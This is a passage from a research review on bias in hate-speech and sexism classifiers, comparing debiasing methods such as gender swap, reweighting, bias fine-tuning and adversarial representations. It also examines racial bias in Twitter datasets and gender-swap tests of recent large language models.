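Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) explain in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* that gender swap assumes the gender in a sentence should not change its label once the rest of the sentence is known. The method also assumes that the rest of the sentence is equally likely with either gender, which is false for sentences like "He gives birth." It becomes impractical when there are many groups to swap.

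Zhang and colleagues propose weighting the training examples instead. Each text gets the weight Q(y)/P(y|z), where Q(y) is how common its label should be overall and P(y|z) is how common that label is among texts with the same identity term. In the Wikipedia comments that Dixon's team released, 57.4% of those containing "gay" are toxic, compared with 9.6% of all comments. With 9.6% as the target rate, a toxic comment containing "gay" gets a weight of 0.096/0.574, or 0.17, and a harmless one gets 0.904/0.426, or 2.1. After weighting, the word no longer predicts the label, and the method requires no new sentences. They report that it reduced bias about as well as adding or altering data did.

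Gender swap's assumption that the label stays the same is the more serious problem for a dataset of sexist tweets. If "women" is changed to "men" in "Women shouldn't commentate on football", some readers would still call the sentence sexist and others would just find it strange. Another line of research changes the label along with the text. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) studied training data in which people had edited sexist texts as little as possible to make them non-sexist, for instance by changing the gendered words.

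A BERT model (a pre-trained language model) also trained on these edits did better overall on new tweets containing gendered words. It missed 33% of the sexist tweets, down from 64%, but wrongly flagged 37% of the harmless ones, up from 16%. On the *HateCheck* cases about women, the false positive rate rose from 32% to 49%, and edits to gendered words produced the most false positives. Sen and colleagues think such edits teach a model to rely on the gendered words themselves. The share of sexist texts in the training data also rose, from 44% to 50%, so part of the increase in false positives may come from the model flagging more texts of every kind.

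They did not test gender swap, and their result is not evidence against it. If anything, the result supports keeping the label when the aim is to protect harmless sentences about women, because flipping the label trains the classifier to treat gender as what makes a text sexist. Keeping the label leaves some swapped tweets with a doubtful label, which Park and colleagues did not count.

Recent language models can show the opposite gender bias. Wang and Song gave four models the same hateful sentences about seven groups. Two models missed the sentences about women more often than those about the other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. The worse model's explanations tended to describe the sentences about women as personal dislike, but described the same words as an attack on a group when the target was, say, Muslims. As their own remedy, Wang and Song added *HateCheck*'s definition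 of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the instructions, but the gap remained.

Simple swapping still does well in some newer comparisons. In *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025), a classifier's accuracy initially differed by 7.2 points between the genders. The gap fell to 1.9 points with training sentences rewritten by a language model, and to 0.7 with plain pronoun swaps. The paper recommends the rewriting for its greater variety, although the gaps alone do not support that choice.

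Park and colleagues' claim that their methods "can easily be extended" to other identities, such as race, looks optimistic. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) describes a more careful form of swapping, in which a language model helps choose the words and check the results. Human reviewers of a 100-sentence sample confirmed that, for gender, this method produced more grammatical and factually correct sentences than basic swapping. But for age and religion, it could handle only a limited number of complex real-world sentences.

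### Does the effect survive further training?

Bias fine-tuning depends on the network keeping the benefits of its first dataset while it learns from the second. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues tested this in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), using RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, and two hate speech datasets, from the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. Like Park and colleagues, they trained the model on one dataset, replaced the output layer and then trained it on the other. In some runs they also reduced bias during the first round by penalising the model whenever removing a group's name from a text changed its prediction.

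The table shows the summed differences in false positive rate between identity terms, measured on the template sentences from Dixon's team. Lower is better.

| Training | Final dataset: Gab | Final dataset: Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
| Final dataset only | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Other dataset first, no penalty | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Other dataset first, with penalty | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Final dataset only, with penalty | 4.2 | 3.8 |

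The second row is the closest to bias fine-tuning, although neither dataset was chosen for being less biased. The reductions of 30% and 28% are close to the 29% and 31% that Park and colleagues found in their two GRUs. The 30% and 28% figures are uncertain because the results for training on the final dataset alone varied by more than 5 points between runs. Training on Stormfront first made the Gab model slightly worse on real sentences from *The New York Times*, where it classified 67% of harmless sentences correctly instead of 72%.

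Applying the penalty during the final round worked far better than either form of transfer. Jin and colleagues also tried to preserve the first round's effect by freezing most of the network or discouraging changes to it. These were stronger versions of Park's slow learning rate, but in most cases they did not reduce bias further.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, offer a reason. They altered RoBERTa in several ways before training it to recognise toxic Wikipedia comments or to guess people's occupations from their biographies. One alteration subtracted a bias direction from the embeddings, much as Bolukbasi's algorithm does. This made the model less stereotyped, but the occupation classifier built on it was about as biased as before. For toxic comments, the final training data mattered more than the model's earlier associations. When the toxic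 share of comments mentioning a group was 10% higher, the false positive rate for that group was 6.3% higher.

Bias fine-tuning ends with training on the sexist tweets, the more biased of the two datasets. According to Steed's account, most of the bias should then return, and it did in Park's results.

The same study raises a doubt about gender swap in newer systems. Park's networks began with pre-trained embeddings but had to learn everything else from the tweets. When Steed and colleagues deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term from the final training data, bias fell in a model without pre-training but hardly at all in a pre-trained one, which had already formed its associations during pre-training. Swapping words in a few thousand tweets might also do little to reduce bias in a pre-trained model.

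One answer is to swap pronouns earlier, in a language model's pre-training data. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes an experiment that did this wherever the documents mentioned stereotyped professions. Gender bias fell in both model sizes tested, but the experiment again measured bias about occupations, where debiasing had worked before.

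## What the lab and other researchers did next

Fung's group did not pursue the three remedies in its later classifiers of offensive and sexist text. Its next paper on social bias was about chatbots. In *Exploring Social Bias in Chatbots using Stereotype Knowledge*, a four-page workshop paper, Lee, Madotto and Fung (2019) used knowledge about stereotypes to test chatbots for sexism and racism and to compare them with people. They called the problem relatively unexplored.

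### The lab's later classifiers

The group returned to detection in 2020 with an entry for OffensEval, a competition in which every team classifies the same test tweets. In *Kungfupanda at SemEval-2020 Task 12*, Dai, Yu and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on 13,240 tweets with up to three labels each. The first label shows whether a tweet is offensive, the second whether it has a target, and the third whether the target is an individual, a group or something else. Any tweet with a target is offensive by definition, so the second and third labels also provide information about the first. One shared BERT model feeds three output modules, and training minimises a weighted sum of their errors.

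Five copies of the model voted on each tweet. They reached an F1 of 91.51% and came 7th of 85, while the winner scored 92.23%. Plain BERT trained on the same tweets scored 90.88%, so the extra labels and the voting together added about 0.6 points.

Dai and colleagues also tried a two-stage training method that resembles bias fine-tuning. They trained BERT first on about 9 million tweets with machine-generated scores and then on the smaller, hand-labelled set. This changed F1 by less than a point on each of their two test sets, and they attribute the small effect to noise in the larger dataset. They report only F1, which doesn't measure whether the system treated sentences about women and men alike. They cite Park and Fung's 2017 classifier but not the bias paper.

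In 2022, the lab worked with Meta AI on a problem that had affected the sexist-tweet dataset from the start, which is that people disagree about what sexism is. An ordinary classifier learns one fixed definition from its labels. In *Enabling Classifiers to Make Judgements Explicitly Aligned with Human Values*, Bang, Yu and colleagues (2022) instead gave the classifier a written value along with each text. For example, the correct label for "Nursing is a job for women" is "sexist" if the value is that men and women are equally capable of any role, "non-sexist" if the value is that biological differences make certain roles more suitable for women, and "not applicable" if the value concerns something else, such as equal pay.

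Bang and colleagues took 19 categories of sexism from an existing dataset and wrote a value and a counter-value for each. They had OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, write about 100 example texts for every value. They used these texts to train three much smaller models, whose names begin with "VA" for "value-aligned". In the table, "few-shot" means that OPT-175B classified the texts itself after seeing 20 examples. The last column shows the results for three categories that the researchers left out of training.

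| Model | Weighted F1, all categories (%) | Weighted F1, unseen categories (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.5 | – |
| OPT-175B, few-shot | 54.8 | 30.2 |
| ALBERT, reworded human examples | 58.8 | 40.6 |
| VA-ALBERT | 70.8 | 53.1 |
| VA-RoBERTa | 73.8 | 56.6 |
| VA-BART | 74.4 | 55.9 |

VA-BART, which has 110 million parameters, scored almost 20 points higher than the model that generated its training data. The abstract gives the VA models' lead over the alternatives as at least 15.56%, but that figure is VA-BART's lead over the best alternative, in percentage points. VA-ALBERT's lead is 12 points.

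The test is also easier than it looks. A value always goes with "sexist" and a counter-value with "non-sexist", unless the text is off the topic. A model that has memorised which values are which only has to judge whether the text and the value concern the same subject. The drop of 17 to 18 points on unseen categories is consistent with such memorisation. Every test text also comes from a collection of sexist content, so the test has no harmless sentences about women that the classifier could wrongly flag. The results therefore can't show whether stating the definition would have helped with the error that Park found in 2018.

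Bang and colleagues argue that society, including ethicists and social scientists, rather than engineers should choose a model's values. They think engineers should build models that can apply whichever values people supply.

### Racial bias in the same tweets

Researchers outside the lab soon asked whether the same datasets were biased in other ways. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) describe the 2018 paper as an extension of Dixon's work. Drawing on the 2018 paper, they avoided pre-trained word embeddings to keep out bias from outside the tweets, and trained logistic regression on sequences of up to three words.

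Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets, including both from the 2018 paper, and ran them on tweets in two varieties of English. Earlier researchers had matched tweet locations with census data to work out which words were typical of which neighbourhoods. Davidson's team used those findings to pick 1.1 million tweets by people whose language resembled that of Black neighbourhoods ("black-aligned") and 14.5 million by people whose language resembled that of white ones ("white-aligned"). They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each group and compared how often the classifiers applied each label.

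The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets labelled 8.3% of the black-aligned tweets sexist, compared with 4.8% of the white-aligned ones. The one trained on Founta's tweets, the "less biased" source in the 2018 paper, labelled 17.8% of the black-aligned tweets abusive and another 11.1% hateful, compared with 8.0% and 6.1% of the white-aligned ones. With the two labels merged, as Park and colleagues had done, it flagged 28.9% of black-aligned tweets and 14.1% of white-aligned ones. The black-aligned rate was about 2 times the white-aligned rate, compared with 1.7 times for the sexist label, so Founta's dataset did no better on race despite doing much better on gender.

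Nobody had labelled the test tweets for abuse, so these figures are not false positive rates. Black-aligned tweets might contain more of the words that annotators consider abusive. To check, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained a particular word, first a racial slur that many African Americans use casually and then a common sexist insult. They report that the Founta classifier labelled black-aligned tweets with the sexist insult hateful 2.7 times as often as white-aligned ones, but labelled correspondingly fewer of them abusive. With the hateful and abusive labels merged, it flagged at least 99.5% of the tweets containing either word in both groups, so there was almost no racial gap.

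The two words don't explain the whole disparity. They are more common in black-aligned tweets by only about 3 percentage points, while the share of flagged tweets differs by almost 15 points. Other swear words and harmless features of the dialect could each account for part of the rest. Davidson and colleagues expect that both play a role, but they did not examine which words drove the predictions.

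Maarten Sap and colleagues studied the same problem in 2019 and traced part of it to the people who label the data. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), they found that models were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if the tweets were in African American English or by people who identified themselves as African American. When annotators were told which dialect a tweet was probably in, they became significantly less likely to call it offensive. A table in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) indicates that Sap's data included Founta's tweets. The labels on those tweets may be unreliable for other reasons too. Davidson and colleagues point out that 48% of Founta's crowd workers were in Venezuela, and that nobody had checked whether this affected their judgement of English tweets.

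This matters for bias fine-tuning, which begins with training on Founta's tweets. That training might lead a network to treat African American English as a sign of abuse, even as it makes the network less sensitive to the word "woman". Park and colleagues did not measure racial bias, so the size of this side effect is unknown. Later researchers tried to remove the racial cue directly. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020), for example, describes how to train classifiers on Founta's tweets and another dataset while suppressing signs of dialect.

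### How later papers used the study

Many citations of the 2018 paper are brief. In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) cite it, among other work, as evidence that language systems built for particular tasks, such as toxicity detection, show gender bias. In their own study, they had two language models rewrite 640 short texts and found that the models often added "he" or "she" where the original gave no gender.

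*Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, a 2019 survey by Sun, Gaut and colleagues, cites the paper for its use of FPED and FNED and lists bias fine-tuning among debiasing methods. It also reports that gender swap reduced both gaps "by a wide margin" in a convolutional network, which is fair, although gender swap helped that network least. One of the survey's tables mistakenly credits Park and colleagues with finding that sentiment analysis systems associate female phrases with anger, but the 2018 paper tested no sentiment systems. The finding probably belongs to Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad, whose test sentences for such systems the survey also covers.

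Garg and colleagues list the paper among attempts to reduce gender bias and link it to three datasets: Founta's, Waseem and Hovy's, and Waseem's smaller collection. It is the only such attempt they list for Founta's tweets, which overstates what Park and colleagues did. They used those tweets to help debias a classifier of sexist tweets, not a classifier that predicts Founta's own labels. Garg and colleagues' table lists seven studies of racial bias and four of gender bias. The table covers only a sample of the literature, but it suggests that race had drawn more attention by then.

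The closest technical successor comes from Yonsei University in Seoul. Park and Cho (2023), in *Adversarial Discriminator to Mitigate Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, open with the "good woman" example and measure bias with FPED and FNED, citing the 2018 paper for both. (Jaeil Park is a different researcher from Ji Ho Park.) They leave the training tweets alone and change the numbers that represent a whole sentence inside the classifier. Their aim is to find a representation V′ that maximises

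I(V′; X) − β·I(V′; G)

Here X is the original sentence representation and G is the gender of the words in it. I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, and β sets how heavily to penalise gender information. This is a version of the information bottleneck, a method that compresses data to keep only the wanted information.

A network compresses the 768 numbers that a BERT model produces for a tweet into 400. Park and Cho train three other networks on the result. A discriminator, trained only on tweets with gendered words, predicts whether those words are male or female. A classifier predicts abuse, and a decoder reconstructs the original numbers. Park and Cho then freeze the discriminator and the classifier, assign the gender labels at random and continue training. The compressed numbers shift until the discriminator can no longer distinguish male from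 female words, while the classifier and decoder preserve the information about abuse and content.

They compared this with three existing methods, OSCaR, SentDebias and INLP, which all alter or remove a gender direction, much like Bolukbasi's algorithm. The table shows the results for Waseem and Hovy's tweets as percentages, so an FPED of 1 here equals 0.01 in the 2018 paper. The "swapped" test set contains the tweets that have gendered words, plus copies with the gender swapped.

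| Method | Original tweets: AUC | FPED | FNED | Swapped tweets: AUC | FPED | FNED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8 | 1.57 | 9.35 | 86.7 | 0.39 | 0.94 |
| OSCaR | 88.4 | 1.32 | 4.43 | 84.2 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| SentDebias | 90.6 | 1.36 | 5.27 | 84.5 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| INLP | 86.2 | 24.6 | 6.13 | 77.9 | 16.8 | 9.87 |
| Park and Cho | 90.5 | 0.45 | 3.85 | 86.5 | 0.08 | 1.42 |

Across Park and Cho's four datasets, the new method reduced the gap in 14 of 16 comparisons with the untreated model and lowered AUC by at most 1.8 points. It wasn't always the best method tested; on Founta's original tweets, OSCaR had a smaller FPED. Park and Cho did not test gender swap or bias fine-tuning, two of the 2018 paper's methods, so their results don't show whether the more elaborate method beats adding swapped tweets to the training data.

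On swapped tweets, the untreated model has an FPED of 0.39%, or about 0.004, whereas the 2018 networks with word2vec had an FPED of 0.25 to 0.31 on the templates. One likely reason is that a real tweet contains many other words, so exchanging "she" for "he" seldom changes the classification, while "You are a good woman" has few other words to classify it by. Another is that Park and Cho's model had been pre-trained, first on ordinary text and then on offensive tweets. The model and the test sentences both differ between the two studies, so it's impossible to say how much each contributed.

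### Swapping groups in large language models

Many researchers and platforms now classify text with large language models, which they give instructions instead of training on tweets. Wang and Song ran the most direct recent test of whether such models repeat the error found in 2018. They took 421 sentence templates from *HateCheck* (325 hateful and 96 harmless) and filled each with seven groups in turn (women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants). Four models from Chinese developers classified the sentences in September 2026. All four had an overall balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases) of at least 95%.

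For each template, they compared a model's error on one group with its average error on the other six. On harmless sentences about women, the difference ranged from −1.2 to +1.4 percentage points across the four models. With 96 templates, one sentence changes the rate by about one point, so the models flagged harmless sentences about women at practically the same rate as those about the other groups. The 2018 classifiers trained on sexist tweets had differed by 14 to 37 points between the genders.

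Reclaimed slurs accounted for most of the larger gaps in the full test set. For example, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, but 8 of its 13 errors on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs. On identical templates, a smaller gap of 3.6 points remained (95% interval 0.2 to 7.8).

Two of the four models missed far more hateful sentences about women than about other groups. Hy4 Preview missed 30 of the 325 about women, compared with an average of about 3 for the other groups, a gap of 8.3 percentage points. DeepSeek Flash missed 16, compared with an average of about 2, a gap of 4.4 points. The other two models had gaps of 1.6 points or less. Röttger's team had found a similar weakness in older models in their original tests, where fine-tuned BERT models made about twice as many errors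 on abuse of women as on abuse of other groups.

The experiment with a written definition is also relevant to Bang's proposal to supply values explicitly. With *HateCheck*'s definition in the instructions, Hy4's gap for women was still 6.7 points and DeepSeek's was 2.6. Both differ from the results without the definition by little enough to be chance. However, the definition does not mention immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Its explanations mentioned that immigrants were not on the definition's list. Hy4 therefore followed the definition where that meant excluding a group, but did not reliably apply it to women, whom the definition covers.

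The models also classified a broader range of abuse as hateful than the benchmark does. All four misclassified the same 26 cases, 24 of which were abuse of individuals or of unprotected targets, such as "You are human garbage". *HateCheck* labels these non-hateful because they attack no protected group. A similar mismatch of definitions complicates the 2018 results.

Wang and Song tested only English sentences and no model from a Western developer. *HateCheck* has also been public for years, so the models' training data may include its sentences, which could make the models look better than they would on new text.

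In a related study, *Unequal Verdicts*, Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) tested whether a speaker's gender affects how language models judge the truth of a statement. They took 8,243 statements from a fact-checking dataset and gave each speaker's job title in neutral, male and female forms, such as "Assembly Member", "Assemblyman" and "Assemblywoman". Six language models then judged whether each statement was true. Switching the title from male to female changed 6.5% to 23.6% of the verdicts, depending on the model.

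Those percentages probably exaggerate the effect of gender. The models ran at their default settings, which normally include some randomness, so a model might change its verdict when given the same prompt twice. Chalehchaleh and colleagues ran everything five times but do not report how often verdicts changed between identical runs. The least stable model, Llama-3.2 3B, changed about 23% of its verdicts between any two of the three forms, which looks more like general instability than a response to one gender.

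The net change is more informative because random changes in opposite directions tend to cancel out, as they also do in FPED and FNED. The net effects were small. Gemma-3 12B and Llama-3.1 8B, which showed the clearest bias, labeled statements false about 2.3 percentage points more often when the speaker was male. Phi-4 and Qwen-3 did so more often when the speaker was female, but by less than one point. GPT-4.1 Mini showed no significant bias in either direction.
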